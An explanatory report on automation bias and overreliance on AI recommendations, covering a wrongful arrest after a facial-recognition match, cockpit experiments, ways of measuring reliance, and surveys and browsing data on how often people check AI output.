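# Automation bias and overreliance on AI recommendations: what surveys show and what follows from it

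## What are automation bias and overreliance, and how are they measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots and flight computers. Researchers now apply the term to doctors who read scans with AI software, officials who use risk scores and people who ask chatbots questions. The bias does most harm when the system is wrong, because the person who could have caught the mistake acts on it instead.

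An arrest in Reno, Nevada, is a fairly pure example. Early on 17 September 2023, facial recognition software at the Peppermill casino matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned months earlier for sleeping on the premises. Killinger had a Nevada driving licence in his own name. Police officer Richard Jager compared it with the banned man's licence. The other man was five years older and 50 pounds lighter, had a different eye colour and lacked Killinger's endorsements for driving large trucks. A records check found both licences valid. Jager decided that Killinger probably had a contact at the licensing office who had given him a second identity, and arrested him. Fingerprints taken at the jail confirmed Killinger's identity, and he went home after about eleven hours in custody.

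This is the plaintiff's account, from his lawyer Keyser-Cooper's *Complaint* (2025), but much of it quotes footage from the officer's body camera. In the footage, Jager tells a jail employee that he half believes Killinger, then returns to the software's "100 percent match". Jager has since testified that the arrest should never have happened and that the match needed corroboration, according to an amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The casino has settled, and the city is now also a defendant. Burt (2026) was still covering the case in October 2026, in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

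Reno's police had no policy on facial recognition, but a written policy may not be enough. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky lawsuit in which the department's rules reportedly treated a match as a lead only. The plaintiff says a detective arrested him on the match alone. The judge let the suit go ahead, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

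Overreliance is narrower than automation bias. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a literature review for Microsoft, defines it as accepting incorrect AI output. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting or ignoring correct output. One source of it is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

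Automation bias is a tendency in a person, while overreliance happens in a particular decision, and either can occur without the other. A person who accepts a wrong answer after checking it carefully and failing to find the flaw has overrelied without showing any bias. Someone who accepts every answer without checking may be badly biased, yet make no errors in a week when all the answers happen to be right.

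### From cockpits to AI advice

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. Flight computers were by then taking over route planning, navigation and much of fault detection, and the aviation industry had promoted them as a cure for human error. Mosier and Skitka suspected that the computers would also lead to new errors. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a study in which pilots of computerised aircraft flew scenarios where the automation could mislead them. They define automation bias as using the automation's signals as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as when a pilot relies on an alert instead of checking for themselves.

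Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. They make an error of commission, as Jager did, when they act on a wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite other evidence.

In *Automation*, her final report on a research agreement with NASA, Skitka counted both kinds of error. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target in a simplified flight display while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Each student faced 100 such events. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. By design, the aid did not announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The students who had it knew that it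 could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and only one of them followed none. Excessive trust in the aid does not explain this very well, since on average these students believed it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%.

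Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. The aid itself was right on 88, so students who had both the aid and accurate instruments did roughly as well as the aid alone. Someone who looked only at total accuracy would have recommended installing the aid, perhaps correctly, but would have missed the new class of mistakes it created.

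In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify each directive or adding the word "Verify" to every message. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

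The cockpit researchers also recognised dangers other than overreliance. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises misuse as overreliance, disuse as underreliance, and abuse as imposing automation without regard to the people it affects.

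Researchers who studied monitoring also used the term complacency, for watching a system too loosely because it seems dependable. They still dispute whether complacency differs from automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, report that some researchers separate the two by their causes, while Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that both grow out of the same processes of attention and decision. Romeo and Conti use the words interchangeably, which obscures a difference. Complacency is a failure to look, whereas Jager held both licences and ran a records check but misjudged how much weight to give what he saw.

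The definition of automation bias has changed little as it has been applied to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The work of checking outputs has changed more. Skitka's students could verify a directive by glancing at a nearby gauge, whereas a person with a chatbot's summary of a long document may have to read the document to verify it.

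### Why agreement is a poor measure

To judge whether reliance was appropriate, a researcher needs to know whether the AI was right in each decision and whether the person followed it, which gives four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and its user follows 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | AI is right (80) | AI is wrong (20) |
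|---|---|---|
| Person follows | 76, appropriate reliance | 15, overreliance |
| Person overrides | 4, underreliance | 5, appropriate reliance |

The user agreed with the system 91 times out of 100, an override rate of 9%. The overreliance rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The underreliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. After all the reviewing, 81 final decisions are correct, one more than if nobody had reviewed anything. (An error of omission fits the same grid, if silence counts as a recommendation to do nothing.)

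An organisation that keeps a log of accepted and rejected recommendations would see only the 91%. Very different reviewers could have produced that figure:

| Reviewer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 91% | 75% | 5% |
| Overrides only wrong advice | 80 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 91% | 55% | 0% |
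| Overrides only right advice | 71 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 91% | 100% | 11% |
| Flawless reviewer of a better system | 91 of 91 | 0 of 9 | 91% | 0% | 0% |

A reviewer who overrode nine of 100 recommendations at random would still have a 91% agreement rate. Agreement and override rates alone therefore don't show whether reviewers are thinking about the recommendations or catching errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this objection to two common measures, the share of decisions in which people agree with the AI and the share in which they switch to its answer. The paper reviews 22 experiments that went beyond these measures. Of those, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, so much of the literature examines only one of the two ways reliance can go wrong.

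Both columns matter because a reviewer can trade one error for the other. Peh and colleagues treat checking as signal detection, the theory that psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the person corrects and F the share of right outputs that the person wrongly changes. Skill at telling them apart is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The person's general reluctance to override is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. For the invented user H is 0.25 and F is 0.05, so d′ is about 0.97 and c about 1.16. Drawing lots would give a d′ of zero. This user has some skill, then, and a strong lean towards acceptance.

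Telling such a person to be more sceptical could make their decisions worse. If they stopped leaning towards accepting recommendations and kept the same skill, they would catch about 69% of the wrong recommendations but also wrongly reject about 31% of the right ones. Only 69 of the 100 decisions would be correct, down from 81. Their overreliance rate of 75% looks like carelessness, but in this case it goes with better decisions than they would make without the lean. Only a better ability to spot errors would improve their decisions much.

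In the Reno case, Jager thought that the two photographs looked like the same man. Perhaps the software persuaded him, or perhaps he would have thought so anyway. Experimenters distinguish these possibilities by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance if the two answers already match. Cases are informative when a person starts out right and gets wrong advice, or starts out wrong and gets right advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in computational pathology, describes an earlier proposal to measure the bias by the correct judgments that people abandon for erroneous output.

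The choice of measure can change the result greatly. Suppose the invented user had given first answers and was initially right on eight of the 20 items where the AI was wrong, then kept five of those answers and switched to the AI's on three. They would have made the other 12 errors without the AI. Overreliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, by the simple count and 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, by the stricter one. If the user was also initially right on 60 of the other 80 items, the three abandoned answers are about 4% of all their correct first answers.

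Published studies use different denominators to calculate overreliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with help from two AI systems, reports that the AI misled people 1.7% of the times when they were initially correct, and that they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help. Both figures are low, but the 1.7% isn't comparable to a 75% from a study that divides by the number of wrong recommendations.

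Asking for a first answer can also reduce the overreliance being measured, because it makes people think before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis list designs of this sort among the interventions that have improved reliance. In their review, 20 of the 22 experiments used a two-step or multi-step procedure, so the results may understate overreliance when people see the AI's answer first.

### What surveys, usage records and experiments can show

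Surveys record people's own accounts of how often they check AI output, how much they trust the system, and what they do when an answer looks odd. If large shares of respondents admit to using AI output unchecked, they provide useful evidence of behaviour that employers and software companies may not be able to see. But surveys cannot give an overreliance rate, because people who accepted a wrong answer mostly do not know it was wrong. Peh and colleagues add that self-reports capture what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself. They cite a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, three of which tested performance.

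Usage records are better evidence of what people did. A log can record every acceptance, edit and override, and sometimes the seconds spent on each. It seldom shows whether the output was right, and it misses any checking done elsewhere, on paper or in another window. Biometric Update reports that Jager says he had made such arrests up to hundreds of times before. A list of those arrests would likewise show how readily he accepted a match, but not how many of the matches were wrong. The wrong match in Killinger's case came to light because fingerprints contradicted it, but errors that nobody contests may never be recorded.

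Researchers can measure overreliance directly by planting errors in an AI's output, because they then know which outputs are wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces much of this work to the "judge-advisor" method, in which a person receives advice and must decide what to do with it. Psychologists first used the method to study advice between humans. But these experiments are less realistic than studies of people at work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI. Unlike a clinician, a student in a laboratory loses nothing by being wrong, has no colleague to ask, and has no patients waiting.

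Experimenters also need enough errors to count, so they often plant more than a good system would make in ordinary use. An overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Multiplying it by the system's error rate gives the share of all decisions in which people accept a wrong output. The invented user, with 75% overreliance and a system that is wrong 20% of the time, accepts a wrong answer in 15 of every 100 decisions. With a system that is wrong 2% of the time, the same overreliance rate would give 1.5 in every 100, though the user's habits might change after a long run of correct answers.

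## How many people say they use AI output without checking it?

About two thirds of employees who use AI at work say they have relied on its output without evaluating it. Fewer say they do this habitually. In two commercial surveys, about 35% of respondents said they seldom check, and in the largest academic survey only 4% of employees said they never do. Much of the variation comes from what each question counts, so the same respondents can appear careless or careful depending on which answer is reported.

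### What employees say

The two-thirds figure comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). A University of Melbourne team surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Of these, 32,352 had jobs. The university and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG funded the study, and the team ran it independently.

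The questions about careless use began "At your work, how often have you…", with answers on a scale from "never" to "very often". For "relied on AI output without evaluating the information", 34% answered "never", 24% "rarely", and 42% "sometimes", "often" or "very often". The published 66% includes everyone who did not answer "never", so it counts a person who skipped a check once last year the same as one who skips it every day. The team calculated the 56% who said they had made mistakes because of AI in the same way, from 25% who answered "rarely" and 31% who answered "sometimes" or more often. The other 44% answered "never".

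Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees how often they "verify the accuracy of AI output before using it". Of the employees, 4% answered never, 40% rarely or sometimes, and 56% most of the time or always. These answers fit the others fairly well, since 44% verify less than most of the time and 42% at least sometimes rely on output they have not evaluated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% usually verify AI output but have relied on some without evaluating it, because the 56% who usually verify and the 66% who have relied on unevaluated output add up to 122%.

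The 56% who reported mistakes are harder to interpret. The figure leaves out mistakes that employees never noticed. But as Gillespie and colleagues point out, "due to AI" also covers cases where the output was right and the employee misread it. The figure also counts trivial mistakes the same as serious ones.

Students reported more unchecked use of AI than employees did. The sample included 2,499 students, most of them in universities or colleges. Of those who used AI in their studies, 76% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 49% had done so at least sometimes. Yet 52% said they regularly engage critically with AI, about the same share as among employees. Students also have more occasions both to check and to skip checking, because 83% use AI for their studies at least every few months, compared with 58% of employees who use it that often for work.

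A more recent American survey asked about editing instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 1,106 employed adults from 10 to 19 July 2026, and reported the results in *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). For each of ten common work tasks, such as analysing data, reading documents and maintaining records, workers said whether they used AI, how much of the task it did and how much they edited its output.

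Across these tasks, workers used 6% of outputs unchanged and about 60% with only minor edits, or 66% in total. The Melbourne figure is also 66%, but this is a coincidence, since it is a share of people rather than outputs. Workers revised another 27% of outputs more extensively. Epoch AI suggests that workers may keep most outputs because they find them useful, but warns that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality. It also found no consistent relationship between editing and time saved.

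Resume Now, which sells software for writing CVs, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults through the online platform Pollfish in December 2025 for its *AI Oversight Gap Report*. The company's headline was that 35% "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output before using it. That figure combines the 18% who said they usually trust the output as it is with the 17% who said they review it only when something seems off. Another 25% said they review it most of the time and 40% said they review it every time, so the headline could also have been that 65% usually or always review AI output.

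### What the public says

*AI chatbots* (2026), from the consumer security software company F-Secure, describes an April 2026 survey about chatbots in everyday life as well as at work. It covered 1,500 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, and the questions for AI users had between 1,045 and 1,165 respondents. Of these users, 29.9% said they regularly check chatbot answers, 34.6% said they only sometimes do, and 35.5% said they rarely or never do. F-Secure emphasises the 70.1% who don't check regularly, but those who check sometimes may be choosing the answers that matter, so the 35.5% is better evidence of a habit of not checking.

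Even the 35.5% figure is ambiguous. F-Secure's list of key findings describes it as the share of users who rarely or never check responses "that sound confident", but its chart refers to chatbot answers in general. If the question mentioned confident answers, the figure would apply only to those.

F-Secure also asked in two ways why people do not check AI answers. When asked about accepting answers, 47.3% chose the statement that they do not question a response further if it "sounds right", and 21.8% chose a lack of time or energy. When asked what stops them from checking, the most common reply was having no reliable source to check against (37.5%), followed by the answer already looking good enough (34.4%). The first question did not offer lacking a source as an option, so "sounds right" was the leading reason only among those listed. Many people may want to check but have nothing to check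 with.

Traficom, Finland's government regulator for transport and communications, reports in *Artificial intelligence is becoming more common in everyday life* that 77% of consumers who use AI at work or in their studies verify the information against another source. Traficom does not report how often they do this, so the 77% may include people who check only now and then. It also found that 81% of users consider AI easy to use and 36% consider its results unreliable.

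Much of the polling on health and news measures how often people use chatbots and what they think of the answers. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, nearly all of those who used chatbots for health information found it at least somewhat helpful. In an earlier Pew survey, reported by Healthcare Dive, more than 20% of respondents said they used chatbots for health questions at least sometimes. Only 18% rated the chatbots as extremely or very accurate, although nearly half called them very convenient.

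People can find an answer helpful without knowing whether it is right. A clear but partly wrong explanation of a blood test may still calm a patient or prepare them for an appointment. A low opinion of chatbots' accuracy also doesn't show that someone checked a particular answer.

When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025, 9% said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, 16% said rarely, and 75% said never. By February 2026, 13% of Americans said they used chatbots for news, according to The Next Web. Even if all these people accepted the answers without checking them, they would be a small part of the news audience.

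Few people always question other sources either. According to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, about 21% of British adults say they always question the accuracy of mainstream media, and 19% say they always trust it. Questioning a news report takes less work than verifying an AI's answer, so the 21% figure is not directly comparable with the AI surveys. But it suggests that if 40% of workers review AI output every time, as they say they do, that is a high rate of scrutiny by ordinary standards.

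### Why the figures differ

Each survey of checking or editing can support a worrying headline or a reassuring one:

| Survey | Who answered | Worrying version | Reassuring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries, 2024–25 | 66% have relied on output without evaluating it | 56% verify output most of the time or always |
| Epoch AI | US workers, July 2026 | Workers kept 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits | Workers kept only 6% wholly unchanged |
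| Resume Now | US workers, December 2025 | 35% usually trust output as it is, or review it only if something seems off | 65% review it most of the time or every time |
| F-Secure | Chatbot users, US and UK, April 2026 | 70.1% check only sometimes, rarely or never | 64.5% check at least sometimes |
| Traficom | Finns who use AI at work or in studies | 23% did not report verifying against another source | 77% verify against another source |

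**Ever or usually.** A question about whether something has ever happened catches rare lapses as well as habits. Suppose a worker fails to check at random on a share p of occasions. After n occasions, the chance that they have failed at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An employee with a 2% chance of skipping the check on each use has about a 64% chance of skipping it at least once in 50 uses. Employees who checked 98% of the AI output they used could therefore produce almost the same headline figure as the Melbourne study's 66%. The 42% who answered "sometimes" or more often suggest that real employees check much less than 98% of the time, but the 66% figure alone cannot show this.

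Retellings easily lose the distinction between having used unchecked output and doing so routinely. In the body of their study, Gillespie and colleagues write that two thirds of employees report "having relied" on unevaluated output, but their executive summary uses "relying", which sounds habitual. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* refers to employees who "have used" such output. In the Euronews article *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust*, Desmarais wrote that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI's results before using them at work, but 56% in the same study said that they verify output most of the time or always. Desmarais also attributed the mistakes that 56% of employees reported to a lack of fact-checking, although employees were asked only whether they had made mistakes due to AI.

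A headline in the technology magazine TechRadar made a stronger claim, that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them (Cawley, 2026, *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*). None of the surveys in the table found a share nearly that low. Even in F-Secure's survey, which found the least checking, about three in ten users said they check regularly.

The way a survey collects answers probably affects how many people report not checking. F-Secure showed chatbot users a list of risky behaviours and asked which they had engaged in. Only 30.9% chose relying on an answer without checking it at all. Yet 35.5% had said that they rarely or never check, and nearly all of them must have relied on an unchecked answer. The two questions may have had slightly different respondents, but that is unlikely to explain why a smaller share reported the broader behaviour. People probably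 skip items on a long list even when they apply. Gillespie and colleagues asked how often people engaged in each behaviour, and 66% reported doing nearly the same thing.

Eight months after Resume Now warned about unreviewed output, its research was the basis for a much more reassuring story. Human Resources Director ran *No AI takeover* (2026) under the headline that nearly all workers rely on human judgment before turning to technology. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026), which apparently covers the same research, put the share at 97%. Both messages could be true, because a worker may start with their own judgment, consult an AI second, and then accept whatever it produces.

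If heavy users check less often than others, the share of AI outputs that go unchecked can be much larger than the share of people who don't check. Suppose ten colleagues use 100 AI outputs in a week. Nine of them use one output each and check it, while the tenth uses 91 and checks none. Only 10% of the people fail to check, but 91% of the outputs go unchecked. An employer worried about errors would need the second figure, but most surveys provide something closer to the first.

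Epoch AI's figures fall between a count of people and a count of documents. Workers described their editing separately for each of the ten tasks, so a person who used AI for five tasks gave five answers. But a person gave only one answer about analysing data, whether they had used AI on two spreadsheets or hundreds. The "66% of outputs" is therefore a share of workers' descriptions of their tasks. Counting documents would require usage records.

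There is some evidence that people who use AI for more kinds of task check it less. In F-Secure's survey, 41.4% of people who used chatbots for many kinds of task rarely or never checked the answers, compared with 25.8% of people who kept to certain kinds of task or to simple ones. F-Secure suggests that people who use a chatbot for everything may come to trust it in general instead of judging it task by task, or that people who never checked much may be more willing to use it for everything. The survey data can't show which explanation is right. If people who use chatbots for many kinds of task also get the most answers from them, the share of answers that go unchecked would be higher than the share of people who seldom check.

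Epoch AI's figures measure how much workers edit AI output, not how carefully they check it. An analyst who recalculates every figure in an AI-generated table, finds them all correct and changes nothing would be counted among the 6% who used the output unchanged. A colleague who rewrites the opening of an AI-drafted email but misses a wrong date would be counted among those who made minor edits. The results show that workers seldom rework AI output much, which could mean that the output is good, that they accept mediocre work, or that they miss its errors.

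"Checking" can also mean anything from reading a draft through to comparing its numbers with the original document. When F-Secure's respondents did check, 76.8% searched online, 53.5% relied on what they already knew, and about one in five asked the same chatbot again. F-Secure notes that asking again can raise someone's confidence without making the answer more accurate, because the same model is likely to repeat its mistake. Some users (35.3%) had at some time used AI to fact-check AI, which might catch some errors if the second system is different. People who used any of these methods might say they had checked the output.

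Traficom set a stricter standard by asking about checking against another source, yet the Finnish rate is higher than the rates in surveys with looser definitions. National habits may explain some of the difference, but the simpler explanation is that Traficom didn't ask how often people check. Someone who checks only some of the time can truthfully agree both that they verify AI output and that they have relied on it without evaluating it, so respondents look more careful when asked about checking than when asked about skipping checks.

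Epoch AI's survey has the strongest sampling of the five. Ipsos (2026) drew respondents from a panel that it builds by inviting people at sampled addresses, then weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, region, education and income. The margin of error was 3 percentage points for the full group of workers and wider for smaller groups. In a separate analysis of the same survey, Epoch AI counted 469 workers who had used AI for work in the previous week, out of 1,103 with valid answers, so figures for particular tasks can be based on few people's answers.

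Gillespie and colleagues used commercial research panels and matched respondents to each country's population by age, gender and region, but the respondents could still differ from the population in other ways. Half their respondents had a university education, probably more than the adult average in many of the 47 countries, and university-educated people use AI more. In its notes on its method, F-Secure does not say how it found its 1,500 respondents.

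It is unclear who answered Resume Now's question about reviewing AI output. In the survey, 40% of respondents said they had used AI tools for work and 59% said they had not. The answers about reviewing output add up to 100%, and the company attributes them to "workers" without saying how many answered. If all 1,012 respondents did, most were describing how they would handle output they had never used at work. If only the users did, the 35% figure is based on about 400 people. 52% of respondents also said AI plays some role in their working week, more than the 40% who said they had used it. Some of them may have been thinking of AI features inside other software.

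Some people also answer online surveys without reading the questions. To catch them, Ipsos includes an invented AI service in the polls it runs for Epoch AI and removes anyone who claims to use it (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026). Inattention matters most for rare answers. If 5% of respondents clicked at random on a five-point scale, they would add one percentage point to each answer, so a quarter of the 4% who say they "never" verify could be random clicks. Epoch AI also warns that small changes in the wording of its own questions, such as replacing "past week" with "past 7 days", may affect what people report.

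Gillespie and colleagues made their survey anonymous but still think it may understate careless use, because people like to present themselves well. The share who reported verifying most of the time or always (56%) may therefore be too high, and the share who at least sometimes skipped evaluation (42%) too low.

The pressure can also change from year to year. WalkMe, which sells software that guides employees through other programs, surveys American workers annually about AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reports that the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. The 2026 survey had 2,037 respondents. Perhaps fewer workers were doing it, because employers now expect people to use AI and there is less reason to hide it. Or perhaps they were doing it just as much but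 no longer thought of a chatbot's draft as anyone else's work. WalkMe thinks workers have become "more comfortable" rather than more deceptive. In surveys about checking AI output, fewer people could likewise admit to carelessness even if their behaviour hadn't changed.

### Rising use and falling trust

AI use has risen since 2022 without a matching rise in trust, which suggests that people don't rely on AI simply because they trust it. Gillespie and colleagues compared their results in 17 countries with those from their late 2022 survey, which they ran just before the release of ChatGPT. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, and the share who said their organisation used it rose from 34% to 71%. But in most of the 17 countries, people came to see AI as less trustworthy and became less willing to rely on it. In Brazil, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed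 its risks fell from 71% to 44%.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that experience made people more realistic, since employees who use chatbots see the chatbots make errors. That is plausible, but each survey had different respondents, so the results cannot show whether any individual lost trust after a bad answer. What people mean by "AI" has probably changed too. Before ChatGPT, many respondents would have thought of a voice assistant or a recommendation system.

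Across countries at a single point in time, however, trust in AI is higher where more people use it. In emerging economies, 80% of people use AI at least every few months and 57% trust it, compared with 58% and 39% in advanced economies. More exposure to AI therefore does not always go with less trust, though these groups of countries differ in many other ways.

American polls also show use growing. In June 2026, 51% of US adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they use AI chatbots, up from 49% in February. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. More people should say yes to "have you ever used" than to "do you ever use", so the real growth may be larger than these figures show.

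Many frequent users still expect AI to make online information less accurate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a probability sample of 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July 2026. Among those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 49% expected it to harm the accuracy of news and information online over the next ten years, and 19% expected it to help. Among those who had not used it that month, 57% expected harm.

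This does not mean that half of heavy users distrust the answers they get. Someone can worry about fake videos that other people post and still believe what their own chatbot tells them about a tax form. Gillespie and colleagues similarly found that people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effects on society. General questions about trust combine these, but a person deciding whether to check an answer is mostly concerned with technical ability.

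In F-Secure's survey, 83.9% of people who used chatbots at least weekly were concerned about two or more issues with them. Among AI users in general, 89.5% said that checking answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% said they regularly did it. F-Secure calls this gap consistent with automation bias. It may be, but people can accept responsibility for answers without checking every one, and F-Secure didn't record whether the unchecked answers were wrong or whether anything depended on them. F-Secure also claims that people check no more carefully when the subject is sensitive, but its published results don't compare how people check medical or financial answers with how they check trivial ones.

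Lee and colleagues' survey of 319 knowledge workers suggests that people's confidence in AI's ability to do a particular task may be a better predictor of whether they check its output than their general trust in AI.

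## Does observed behaviour match what people say?

Observed behaviour only partly matches what people say. People say they open the sources behind AI answers far more often than browsing records show. It is harder to tell whether they also exaggerate how carefully they check chatbot answers, because a chat log leaves out anything the user did in another window. Surveys mostly miss how much scrutiny differs between kinds of output and how it changes over a long run of approvals, and records are better at showing both.

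### Links under AI search summaries

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that appear at the top of many search pages with links to some of their sources. Readers who doubt a summary can check it by opening a link, and browsing software can record the click. This is one of the few kinds of checking for which there are both survey answers and behavioural records.

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Of those who had seen AI answers in search results, 33% said they always or often click the links in them, 37% said they sometimes do, and 28% said they rarely or never do.

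Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 US adults who let an app track the pages they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

Those figures are hard to reconcile. If the third of people who say they click "always or often" clicked on just a quarter of their searches, and searched as much as everyone else, the overall click rate would be at least 8%. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, and the Reuters Institute surveyed the United States and five other countries. Some respondents may also have been thinking of ordinary search results, which Pew's panel clicked on 8% of visits to pages with a summary. Memory probably explains part of the gap. Someone who opens the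 sources when searching for a drug's side effects, but ignores them when searching for a film's running time, may remember clicking often. Many of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they verify AI answers on health and politics in particular.

People also open fewer ordinary results when a summary appears. Pew's panel clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary, nearly twice the rate on pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without. But Google shows summaries more often for long searches and for questions, so the type of search might account for these differences. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the data with controls for search length, search form and each person's habits, and both differences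 remained. They make no causal claim. They had to repeat the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, so they may have misclassified some pages that people saw in March.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 American users of the Chrome browser in January 2026 and followed each for up to two weeks. A browser extension removed AI Overviews for one randomly chosen group and left Google unchanged for another. It sent a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode, which many abandoned. About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 among people for whom it was hidden, a reduction of 38%. On other searches, the two groups clicked about equally often. The randomised design largely avoids an objection that Google has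 made to earlier studies of this kind, which it dismissed as flawed and based on skewed sets of searches, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and add that links in the summaries received about 8% of all clicks. That roughly fits Pew's data, in which 1% of visits led to a click on a link in the summary and 8% to a click on an ordinary result.

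So the summaries cause people to visit fewer sources, but that doesn't mean people are accepting wrong answers. A person who wants a shop's closing time can read it and leave, which search engineers call "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes one test of a ranking system in which clicks improved while predicted good abandonment fell, so more clicking need not mean better-served users. Before AI Overviews, most people who opened a page were probably looking for an answer rather than checking one, and they saw who had written it along the way. Now that a summary gives them an answer, opening the source is an extra step that people seldom take.

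The habit matters because many people now read the summaries. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever read them, including 72% of those under 30. Chatbot users don't open many sources either. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which ChatGPT had the highest rates of interaction with references, at about 22% for hovering over them and 12% for clicking. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate.

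### Checking inside conversations

Anthropic looked for evidence that users check answers in their conversations with its chatbot, Claude. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), it took 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges, and had a Claude model record whether each contained each of 11 behaviours that it regards as signs of skilled use. Three of these involve evaluating Claude's answers: checking facts that matter, questioning reasoning that doesn't hold up, and noticing that Claude may be missing context.

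About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls artifacts, such as documents, code and apps. Users evaluated Claude's work less often in these:

| Behaviour | All conversations | With artifacts | Without artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checks facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Anthropic reports the differences as 5.2, 3.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The base rates are low, so a difference of a few points meant that users who were making artifacts were about 40% less likely to check facts. The sample included 1,209 artifact conversations, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

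Users making artifacts were more likely than other users to explain their goal (64% against 49.3%) and to ask for revisions (94.1% against 84.5%). Across the whole sample, people who asked for revisions questioned Claude's reasoning far more often than people who did not (17.9% against 3.2%). If questioning depended only on whether people asked for revisions, it would have been slightly more common in artifact conversations (about 17% against just under 16%), but it was less common. Users making artifacts seem to have put more effort into telling Claude what to make and how to change it than into asking whether it was right.

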